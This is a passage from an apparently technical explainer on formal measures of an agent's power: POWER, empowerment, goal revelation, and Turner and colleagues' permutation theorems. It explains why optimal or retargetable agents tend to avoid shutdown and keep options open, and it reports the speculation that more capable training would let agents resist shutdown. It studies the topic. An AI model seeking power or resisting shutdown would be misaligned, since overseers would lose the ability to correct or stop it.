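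The adjustment also creates a new disagreement because it counts trajectories that no goal requires. In the right room of the paper's main environment, an agent that starts in the lower state can stay there, move to the upper state and stay, or alternate between the two. These three trajectories give it a trajectory capacity of 1.58 bits. Alternating is never the only optimal policy, because an agent that prefers one state does at least as well by settling there. If the agent could not return from the upper state, its trajectory capacity would fall to 1 bit, but its POWER would stay at 2/3.

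### Two certain outcomes or four uncertain ones

When the agent makes one choice and then stays where it lands, whole trajectories make no difference. Average optimal value and empowerment can still rank such situations differently if the agent's choices sometimes fail.

In situation A, the agent chooses between two terminal states and always gets the one it chooses. In situation B, it can aim at any of four terminal states. It reaches the one it aims at with probability 0.7 and ends up in each of the other three with probability 0.1. The terminal states' rewards are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

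A has an empowerment of 1 bit and a POWER of 2/3. In B, aiming at the four states equally often makes them equally likely outcomes, which gives 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the agent's target still leaves some uncertainty about where it will land:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits

B's empowerment is the difference, about 0.64 bits. To calculate its POWER, note that the agent aims at the best of the four states, which has a mean reward of 0.8. The other three have a mean of 0.4, so POWER is

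0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Empowerment therefore ranks A above B, while POWER ranks B slightly above A. The next table shows how both measures change with the agent's accuracy in B.

| Chance of hitting the target | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 bits | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.37 bits | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.96 bits | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.64 bits | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.40 bits | 0.64 |
| 25% (no control) | 0 bits | 0.50 |

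The measures disagree about A and B when the agent's accuracy is between about 67% and 81%.

POWER is an average, so each percentage point of accuracy adds the same amount, 0.004. Empowerment falls fastest when errors are first introduced. The first ten percentage points of error remove 31% of the bits but only 13% of the POWER that the agent gains from having control. This is because capacity depends on how well the agent's choice can be inferred from the outcome. Once errors are possible, any outcome might be an error, so even successful attempts are weaker evidence of the choice. POWER falls only because of the errors themselves, and an agent that misses its target still gets an average reward of 0.4.

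The loss of bits therefore depends on whether an observer could mistake a miss for a hit. If every miss in B instead led to a fifth state that the agent could not aim at, an observer could recognise every miss, and empowerment would more than double, to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits. POWER would rise only from 0.68 to 0.71, because the fifth state has a mean reward of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the states that misses previously led to.

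Noise can also reduce average optimal value without reducing empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases because the outcome always reveals which option the agent chose. With independent uniform rewards, however, POWER is 0.667 for the certain outcomes and 0.617 for the coin tosses, because an agent choosing between tosses can't guarantee its favourite outcome.

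B's small lead in POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If each state's reward is 1 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise, the agent nearly always has a good option in A, and getting it reliably matters more than having further options. POWER is then 0.9999 in A and 0.996 in B. If the probability is only 1%, extra options matter more, and POWER is 0.020 in A and 0.028 in B. Empowerment is the same in all these cases.

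### An inequality for single choices

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase human power, and they propose a measure that lies between the other two. It starts from a list of goals a person might have, where each goal is to reach one of a set of states. For each goal g, V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried. Her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum is over goals and the exponent ζ (zeta) controls how heavily the measure penalises unreliable options. If she can achieve any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, the same as empowerment.

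For a single choice, they prove that empowerment is never greater than W if the goals are the individual outcomes, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational. The proof takes the highest probability that any action gives to each outcome. The sum of these probabilities is Z, and W = log₂ Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a reference distribution over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so each action's outcome distribution diverges from the reference by at most log₂ Z bits. The mutual information between actions and outcomes is at most the average divergence from any fixed reference distribution, so empowerment, which is the channel capacity, is at most log₂ Z.

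In situation A, W and empowerment both equal 1 bit. In situation B, with ζ = 1, Z is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so W is 1.49 bits, while empowerment is 0.64 bits. W is therefore higher in B, as POWER is. Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent greater than 1 to reward reliability. With ζ = 2, W in B falls to 0.97 bits, slightly below its value in A.

Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold for longer sequences of choices. The inequality also stops holding as people become less rational, because W falls when someone chooses badly but empowerment does not.

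W can fall when a person gets more options. In one of their examples, she has k options that each achieve a different goal, and she picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures her rationality. With β and ζ both equal to 2, W is 0.63 bits for two options, 1.09 for six, and 0.65 for twenty. Empowerment and ordinary POWER keep rising as k grows.

### From achieving goals to empowerment

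Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig (November 2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect goal achievement with empowerment over any finite number of steps. In their setup, a robot assists a human with one of N possible goals. An observer sees the resulting trajectory but not the goal, and initially considers all N goals equally likely.

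The paper's "individual power" is the logarithm of a sum of success probabilities, like W. Unlike POWER, it has no rewards of different sizes, because a trajectory either satisfies a goal or doesn't. The human follows whatever policy the robot attributes to them, which need not be optimal. The measure also sums success probabilities across goals, while POWER averages optimal value over a probability distribution.

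The main result is a chain of inequalities:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the number of bits that the trajectory reveals about the human's goal. The argument for each step is as follows:

- **Individual power sets a floor on goal revelation.** Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals. An observer can then guess that the human was pursuing whichever goal the trajectory satisfied, and this guess is right at least as often as the human succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the observer can remain given how often the guess is wrong.
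- **Goal revelation is at most the directed information from actions to trajectory.** The goal can affect the trajectory only through the human's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
- **Directed information is at most empowerment.** Empowerment is the maximum over every possible way of acting, and the human's actual behaviour is one of them.

The floor rises with individual power but does not equal it. Individual power can exceed empowerment. In situation B, if each of the four states is a goal and ζ = 1, individual power is 1.49 bits, while every quantity in the chain is 0.64 bits. The quantities in the chain are equal because misses are spread evenly over the other goals, which makes Fano's inequality exact, and because the human aims at each goal equally often, which achieves capacity.

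The converses fail. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, and high goal revelation doesn't guarantee that the human achieves anything.

In the first failure case, the robot chooses which of two sets of controls will respond to the human for the next three steps. One set consists of seven on/off switches that are irrelevant to all four of the human's possible goals. The other lets the human achieve any of the goals.

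| Controls that work | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Controls for the four goals | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximised human empowerment would choose the switches. At each step the human can flip one of the seven switches or none, which gives eight options per step, or 9 bits over three steps. With only four possible goals, the human can use at most 2 bits. The paper measures capacity over whole trajectories, as Turner and colleagues suggested. The original measure, which uses only the final state, would also favour the switches, by 6 bits to 2.3.

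POWER can make the same mistake. If every arrangement of the switches had an independent uniform reward, the switches would also have higher POWER than the useful controls, at 128/129 against 5/6 when γ = 1. POWER favours the useful controls if the reward distribution contains only the human's four possible goals, but choosing that distribution requires knowing those goals.

In the second failure case, a human has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. Someone then swaps the buttons' effects, but the human keeps pressing the same button for each goal. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal. The human's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

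Ordinary POWER would also miss this failure, since an optimal agent would press the other button. The version of POWER for agents that may not act optimally would detect it, provided the modelled human doesn't know about the swap.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations to see how closely the measures agree when nobody has designed the environment to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the human made one choice among eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The averages across all 50,000 states were:

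| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Individual power | 1.228 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Floor from individual power | 0.274 bits |

The chain of inequalities held in every state. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were in 42%. With 50 states, the rate expected by chance is 2%. The disagreements were often minor, and the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

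These conditions favour agreement, since every outcome is a goal and nobody has swapped any controls. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about environments with many details that are irrelevant to every goal, where the switches example suggests that empowerment can be badly misleading. Even in the simulations, agreement weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

The paper states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code. AI models also helped check the work, and the human authors take full responsibility for it. The three inequalities follow in a few lines from standard results, so they are easier to verify than a long new proof.

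### Skills for an unknown reward function

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found a different link between information and reward that concerns the worst case. They studied agents that train before receiving a reward function. Such an agent learns a set of policies, called skills, and tries to make the states it visits reveal as much as possible about which skill it is using. This is close to maximising empowerment, with skills in place of actions.

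When a reward function arrives, the agent starts from the average of its skills, meaning how often it would visit each state if it picked a skill at random. It then adapts. Its penalty has two parts:

- regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets after adapting
- an information cost, which measures how far its new pattern of visits diverges from the one it started with

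Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average of the information-maximising skills gives the smallest penalty of any starting point under the worst possible reward function. That penalty equals the maximum mutual information between skills and states.

This follows from a geometric description of capacity. Capacity is the divergence between a central distribution over states and the policy furthest from it, where the central distribution is the one that makes this divergence smallest. Heitzig and Potham's proof relies on the related fact that the largest divergence from any reference distribution is an upper bound on capacity. At the two-exit junction, if we ignore the time spent at the junction, the central distribution puts half its weight on A and half on B. It is 1 bit away from both always choosing A and always choosing B.

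The theorem compares starting points within one environment, so it doesn't prove that states with more empowerment are better under the worst-case reward function. Across environments, more capacity means a larger worst-case penalty, because the agent has more possible behaviors to adapt to. The penalty is 1 bit at the junction and 0 at L, where only one future is possible. POWER has no adaptation cost and averages over reward functions, so the theorem doesn't connect it to empowerment.

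Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the skills don't cover every goal. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but under a technical condition there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and there can be far more potentially optimal policies. With ten states and four actions, an agent would learn at most ten skills, while there could be up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, such policies. An agent that simply picked its best skill for each new task would therefore perform suboptimally on many tasks.

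The worst-case guarantee also depends on the idealised assumption that the agent adapts by directly adjusting how often it visits each state. Real learning algorithms adjust a policy's parameters and have to explore to find out how this changes which states the agent visits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is "somewhat unrealistic".

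## How the theorems count reward functions by permuting them

POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, so Turner and colleagues wanted a claim about most reward functions that would hold for any distribution.

On the fork with γ = 1, a goal is a set of three numbers, each of which can be any real number. Infinitely many goals favour left and infinitely many favour right. The two groups can be paired off one to one, so neither is larger by ordinary counting.

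Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn at random. With independent uniform rewards, this is 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right, because each of the three terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward. For an observer who is certain that the agent gets 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, the probabilities are 1 for left and 0 for right. There is no agreed prior over the goals of future agents, so a sceptic can always pick one that gives the opposite answer.

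Their solution is to compare each reward function only with rearrangements of itself.

### Orbits

A permutation reassigns rewards among states without changing their sizes or the environment. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

If the rewards on the fork's terminal states are 3, 1 and 0, there are six arrangements:

| L | A | B | Optimal move |
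|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Of the six arrangements, four favour right and two favour left. The formal definition also permutes the rewards of the fork and the junction, which gives 120 arrangements when all five rewards are different. With γ = 1, 80 of these favour right and 40 favour left, the same proportions as before.

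Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, and in an environment with n states, each orbit has at most n! members. The orbits therefore divide the infinite set of reward functions into finite subsets, and the functions within each subset can be counted.

Distributions over reward functions have orbits too. Take the earlier example in which L's reward was uniform between 0.5 and 1 and every other reward was uniform between 0 and 1. Its orbit has five members, one for each state that could have the better range. With γ = 1 they compare as follows:

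| State with the better range | POWER at L | POWER at the junction | Probability that left is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Fork or junction | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

One member of the orbit favours L on both measures and the other four favour the junction. A single known reward function can be treated as a distribution that puts all its probability on that function, so results about orbits of distributions also cover individual reward functions.

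### What "most" means

An inequality holds for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first alternative as strictly favour the second. Members that rate the two equally aren't counted. Turner and colleagues describe this comparison as a vote among the orbit's members.

Suppose the rewards are 1, 1 and 0:

| L | A | B | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Either |
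| 1 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |

Right is strictly better than left for one reward function in the orbit, and left is strictly better for none. If all three rewards are equal, the orbit has one member, for which neither option is better, so the inequality holds with both counts at zero.

This makes "most" weaker than it sounds. The definition would be satisfied even if equally many reward functions favoured each side in every orbit, and the inequality would then hold in both directions. Most of the theorems exclude that case with a second part, which shows that the reverse inequality fails if the favoured side has an extra option that is the only best one for some reward function. This means that strictly more reward functions favour that side in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all of them.

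The definition guarantees that at least half the members of every orbit rate the favoured alternative at least as highly as the other. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, swapping them between states leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, which must rate the favoured alternative at least as highly as the other. The same is true of any other distribution that permutations leave unchanged, such as one that gives a reward of 1 to a single state chosen at random.

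The theorems count every reward function in an orbit equally, although designers may be far more likely to write some than others.

### Why the smaller side never wins

Swapping the rewards of L and A is enough to prove that, on the fork, at least as many permutations of any reward function strictly favour right as strictly favour left. If a reward function strictly favours left, L has the highest reward of the three terminal states. The swap gives that reward to A, so the new reward function strictly favours right. In the table above, (3, 1, 0) becomes (1, 3, 0), and (3, 0, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1).

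The new reward function is a rearrangement of the old one, so it is in the same orbit. Swapping L and A again recovers the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Each reward function that favors left is therefore paired with its own reward function that favors right, so at least as many favor right as left.

The swap need not pair every reward function that favours right with one that favours left. For example, it turns (1, 0, 3) into (0, 1, 3), and both favour right because B has the highest reward.

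The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose every future worth having on the smaller side has a copy on the larger side, and the swap exchanges each state with its counterpart. Then for any reward function that strictly favours the smaller side,

larger side after the swap ≥ smaller side before > larger side before ≥ smaller side after

where each term is the best value available on that side. The first inequality holds because the agent can follow the copy of its old best path and collect the same rewards. The strict inequality is the assumption. The last one holds because any path the agent takes on the smaller side after the swap has a copy that was available on the larger side before it. The swap has reversed the preference. Averages over a distribution of reward functions obey the same chain, which is how the argument extends to POWER.

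The permutation argument doesn't require solving for an optimal policy or knowing how much better one set of choices is than another. This helps because finding the exact probability that one complicated set of choices beats another means measuring the region of reward functions that satisfies a messy system of inequalities.

### Copies at every discount rate

Turner and colleagues define when one side contains a copy of another using the visit distributions from the comparison with Kreps, which record how often an agent expects to be in each state. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some permutation of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The permutation may only swap states in pairs, so applying it twice returns every state to its original place.

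By Proposition 6.6, if the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The copy can leave out any future that is never the only best one. In Turner and colleagues' environment with two rooms, the right room therefore has at least as much POWER as the left for most distributions. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right maps both futures available on the left to futures available on the right, where the agent can also stay in the upper state.

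The proposition also puts shutdown below the left room for most distributions. Turner and colleagues warn that the two results together don't imply that most distributions rank shutdown lowest, the left room next and the right room highest. The distributions that put shutdown below the left room need not be the same ones that put the left room below the right.

**Proposition 6.9** compares two actions available in the same state. It has two conditions:

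- The agent can reach the states that lie beyond each action only by taking that action or one with identical effects.
- The options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, and the swap that shows this leaves all other states alone.

Without the restriction on other states, the swap could change the value of a third action, and we would no longer be comparing the same two things. When both conditions hold, the action that leads to more options seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions and is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, again at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase would tend not to break it, since breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options.

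The copy has to match step by step, and the simple fork fails this test when γ is below 1. L is one step away while A is two, so no swap can turn the path to L into the path to A. The failure matters. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the five states have rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0. Going left is then worth R(L), and going right is worth half the junction's reward plus half the better of R(A) and R(B). There are 20 arrangements:

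| State with a reward of 0 | Favour left | Favour right | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Junction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **4** |

Left wins because a second exit adds little when almost every state is good, and an agent that goes right has to pass through the junction, which may be the one bad state. The same nine-to-seven result holds for any discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1 if we replace 0.9 with a number between γ and 1.

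With independent uniform rewards, right is still more likely to be optimal, with probability 1/2 + γ/6, or 58% when γ is 0.5. So a result about identically distributed rewards can be true in an environment where the claim about every orbit is false.

Lengthening the left branch with a waiting room that offers no choices, placed between the fork and L, makes Proposition 6.9 apply at every discount rate. Swapping the waiting room with the junction, and L with A, then turns the left branch into part of the right one. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries these two propositions need as "hard-to-satisfy" and say that randomly generated environments are unlikely to have the symmetries their theorems require.

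### Long-run behaviour

Matching is much easier when only average reward counts, because the states the agent passes through on the way don't affect the average. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. On the fork, the agent can spend all of that time in L, all of it in A, or all of it in B. Swapping L and A is therefore enough for a match, however long the two paths are.

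Proposition 6.12 is the average-reward version of the result about POWER. If one state's long-run possibilities contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second at γ = 1 for most distributions.

Theorem 6.13, the main result, compares two sets of long-run possibilities open to the same agent. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then for most distributions an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. The states involved in either set must not appear in any other long-run possibility that could be the single best one, for the same reason that Proposition 6.9 restricts its swap.

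Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain. If the agent can also reach some other state with certainty and remain there, then for most distributions, ending up somewhere other than the first state is at least as likely to be optimal as remaining in it. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim does not hold.

| Result | What it compares | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
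| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Any |
| Proposition 6.9 | Two actions, by POWER and by probability of being optimal | Any |
| Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | γ = 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of long-run outcomes | γ = 1 |
| Corollary 6.14 | One resting place and all other long-run outcomes | γ = 1 |

If an advantage is strict at γ = 1 for a particular distribution, then by continuity it also holds when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the rewards. If L has a reward of 0.9, A has 1, and the junction and B have 0, going right is optimal only when γ is at least 0.9.

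The corollary applies only to where an agent stays, not to places it passes through. For example, a robot could idle at the exact centre of a room. Optimal robots tend not to stay there for good, but they may cross it any number of times. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if optimal agents tend to end up elsewhere, they must tend to avoid entering it at all. The claim about shutdown therefore covers any environment that represents shutdown as a terminal state, provided the agent can reach some other place to settle.

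Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a Pac-Man position where going left means immediate death and going another way leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes available. The player should go left if the reward function gives the immediate "game over" screen the highest reward, but for most reward functions, in the sense of the vote, the player should not. The argument doesn't depend on how hard it is to escape the ghost, because at γ = 1 a long and complicated escape doesn't reduce the value of the outcomes it leads to.

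### From identical rewards to any distribution

The earliest version of these results was much narrower, covering only deterministic environments and agents with γ = 1. It also required every state's reward to be drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. Turner's post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* describes how to use that version to answer a sceptic who produces a reward function that favours shutdown and concludes that instrumental convergence is a matter of opinion. The reply is that, under any such distribution, the great majority of far-sighted agents avoid shutdown if there are enough other terminal states. On a fork with k exits on the right, the fraction of agents that avoid shutdown is k/(k + 1).

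The post then uses symmetries to extend the results to agents that discount the future. In its example, a character called Frank chooses between gems that lead to different networks of paths. The old theorems established only that he was equally likely to pick each gem when the discount rate γ was 0, and equally likely to end up in each terminal state when γ was 1. But the paths beyond the blue gem include a copy of the paths beyond the red gems, along with additional paths, so blue is more likely than red to be optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

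Rewards still had to be identically distributed. The post originally sketched proofs without that assumption, but Turner removed them after concluding that the true theorems looked different than he had expected. The published paper has the orbit version, which also covers environments with chance events.

The orbit theorems cover every prior, but their conclusion is weaker than the one for identically distributed rewards. When rewards are identically distributed, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left. For an arbitrary distribution, the theorems show only that at least as many of its rearrangements favor right as favor left, and the distribution someone actually believes in may be one that favors left.

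### Several copies

A guarantee that at least half of the permuted reward functions favor the larger set of options is weak when that set is much larger. Pac-Man has thousands of ways to survive, but the theorems so far would still hold if exactly half of the permuted reward functions favored survival. Turner and colleagues asked in their discussion whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that they can in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

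On the fork, the right side contains two copies of L, one at A and one at B. If a reward function strictly favours left, swapping L with A gives one that favours right, and swapping L with B gives another. The first swap always puts the highest terminal reward at A and the second always puts it at B, so the two swaps never produce the same function, even from different starting functions. Each reward function that favours left therefore has two of its own that favour right, so in every orbit at least twice as many functions favour right as favour left.

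In general, if n swaps each reverse the decision and their results do not overlap, the ratio is at least n to 1. With k exits on the right, at least k/(k + 1) of the votes go to the right in every orbit that has any votes. With a hundred exits, that share is at least 99%. If the left side had two terminal states and the right had five, the right would contain two separate copies of the left's pair, with one state left over, so the ratio would be at least two to one.

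This also makes precise the earlier post's informal remark that if a symmetry occurs twice, an agent should be at least twice as likely to choose the larger side.

### Decision rules that are not optimal

The swap argument uses only one fact about optimal agents, which is that their decision switches when the rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli therefore assume only this fact instead of optimality. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability that the agent's outcome falls in a given set. They call the rule retargetable from a set X to a set Y if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes X more likely than Y into one that makes Y more likely than X. The same proof then shows that in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour Y as favour X.

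Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: being killed by the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. It has the same structure as the fork, with death as L, so we can use the six arrangements of 3, 1 and 0 to show how different rules behave.

| Rule | Left more likely | Right more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest reward | 2 | 4 |
| Pick the outcome with the lowest reward | 2 | 4 |
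| Pick one of the three outcomes at random | 0 | 6 |
| Always go left | 6 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst outcome survives as often as one that seeks the best. If the agent can reach every outcome, the tendency depends on the number of outcomes on each side of the fork, not on competence. The random agent shares this tendency because it chooses a destination at random. An agent that instead chose each move at random, by tossing a coin at the fork, would have no tendency either way.

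The result applies to every agent except the one that always goes left, because no change of rewards will make that agent do anything else. The parameter can also be something other than a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that reads a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the decision, so that rule is retargetable too.

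"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves that any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes is retargetable when one set of outcomes contains copies of another. This means that permuting the rule's parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect its choice from the smaller set to the larger one. The result requires the permuted reward functions to be among those under consideration. If designers would use only a narrow class of reward functions, and permuting them produces functions outside that class, the theorem does not apply to it.

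### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli show what this means for trained agents by analysing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

The analysis begins with the player's first move, a choice among five actions, one of which is going down the ladder. Within each orbit, an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four actions for at least four times as many reward functions as it will choose down. The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then settles on the one with the highest estimate.

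We can infer little from this about survival. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. Counting rewards over first actions then suggests that agents tend not to go down, and so tend to die. Counting rewards over final outcomes suggests that they tend to go down, because most outcomes require staying alive. Both counts are correct, but they permute different things. Turner and Tadepalli regard the tendency over actions as less worrying and less useful, since people mostly want to direct AI systems towards outcomes.

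The outcome is therefore what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one that stays, because it can combine different rooms, scores and inventories. If the reward depends on the final screen and the agent picks the best one, the ratio in favour of leaving is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

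Nobody can search every sequence of 1,000 moves to compute that agent's choices, so the last step concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. The reward is a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, and the permutations rearrange those four amounts among the items.

- **DQN**, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room. No choice of item rewards changes that, so it is not retargetable away from the room.
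- **An algorithm that can explore three more rooms** could find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays and takes the key, the key must be worth more to it than the sword. Swapping the two amounts makes it leave for the sword.
- **Go-Explore**, which was designed for games with rare rewards, can probably explore the whole level, and so should be more retargetable still.

The middle case assumes that every item has a different positive value. It is also a little odd, because the player can hold both the key and the sword. An agent that made full use of what it had learned would collect both and leave the room, whatever the items' values were.

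Turner and Tadepalli call this analysis semi-formal. For the trained agents, it rests on assumptions about what each algorithm can learn, since they did not train agents on permuted rewards and count how many left the room. They speculate from this pattern that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method is useful when changing the reward changes what the agent accomplishes. On this view, the reason current agents don't resist shutdown is that they can't learn the complicated behaviour this requires, and a more capable training process would remove that obstacle. They list cases where the conclusion would not apply or would not be a concern, including agents whose goals match human interests and decision-making that is not retargetable.

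## Why a position valued on average need not be chosen by most goals

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions both by POWER and by the probability of being optimal. POWER is an average over goals, just as the traveller's option value is an average over her possible payoffs. Optimality probability instead counts each goal once, no matter how much better one action is than the other for that goal.

A move can have a positive average value even if most people would reject it. For example, if it gains one person $12 and costs two others $1 each, the average gain is about $3.33 per person, but two of the three would vote against it.

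### A detour with more POWER

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper, notes under a diagram that agents don't always head for the states with the most POWER. Appendix B of the later version proves this with a small environment. A single change to the fork reproduces that environment's numbers.

Suppose that L is no longer a dead end. The agent can stay there forever, as before, or leave for the junction. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the two directions compare as follows:

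| | Left, to L | Right, to the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can still settle | L, A or B | A or B |
| POWER of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being optimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that likes L best goes left. An agent that likes A or B best can get there by either route, but stopping at L on the way takes an extra step. That detour is never the only best plan, because its value is a weighted average of the values of two other plans and so can't beat both. The weights are 1 − γ on staying at L and γ on going straight to the junction. At γ = 1, the extra step doesn't change average reward, and Turner and colleagues break such ties by checking which action is optimal as γ approaches 1.

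Before the change, L had a POWER of 1/2, and going right was optimal with probability 2/3. The new door raises L's POWER to 3/4, but the probability stays at 2/3, and no goal that favoured going right before the change favours going left after it.

The extra POWER comes from the third of goals for which L is best. Under those goals, L exceeds the better of A and B by 1/4 on average, and a third of 1/4 is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Under the other goals, an agent gains almost nothing by going right, because it could go left and still leave at the next step.

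The two measures also disagree when the agent discounts the future:

| Discount rate | POWER at L | POWER at the junction | Probability that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.667 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

With γ at 0.9, an agent that goes left when right was better loses only a tenth of the difference between the two plans, while one that goes right when left was better loses all of it, because there is no way back from the junction. An agent that will learn its payoffs only after the first move should therefore go left, even though most agents that already know their goals go right. If it is patient, it should give up as much as 1/12 in payoff to do so.

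The example doesn't depend on uniform rewards. At γ = 1, L has at least as much POWER as the junction under every reward distribution, because every long-run outcome available from the junction is also available from L. Yet if the rewards of L, A and B are 3, 1 and 0 in some order, four of the six arrangements still favour right. Turner and colleagues conclude that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal. This doesn't contradict Proposition 6.9, which requires that the states beyond each action be reachable only by taking that action, because here the agent can reach the junction after either action.

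### College and trade school

Turner (2019, posting as TurnTrout) gives a version of the same example about careers in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but also lets you attend college afterward. Trade school therefore leaves you with more power, but if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, you go straight to college two times out of three.

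He wrote the post to correct an earlier one, after the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how he had interpreted a theorem. Shah also suggested the college example. The earlier post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, originally had "Provably" in its title.

In the theorem, a state's POWER is the sum of contributions from the paths that lead out of it. At the altered fork with γ = 1, POWER is 3/4. L, A and B each contribute 1/4, because each is best for a third of goals and has an average reward of 3/4 when it is best. The left path therefore contributes 1/4 and the right path 1/2. Shah summarised the result for uniform rewards: if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, the first set must be at least K times as likely to contain the optimal path.

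A path's contribution is its share of the POWER the agent has now, and that share depends on how often the path is optimal. This differs from the POWER of the state the path leads to, which here ranks the two directions in the opposite order. The result therefore doesn't prove that agents seek power, although it sounds as if it does. Turner conceded that the relationship between contributions and optimality was "a bit tautological", since calculating the contributions requires already knowing how often each path is optimal.

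Turner had hoped to prove that agents seek out the future states with the most power, but wrote that the college example "kills any hope" of such a theorem. Another researcher had objected that instrumental convergence shouldn't depend on where the agent starts. Turner thought this was usually right, but that some powerful states are too far out of the way. He still expected a theorem that, from a given state, agents tend to move towards states that give them more control.

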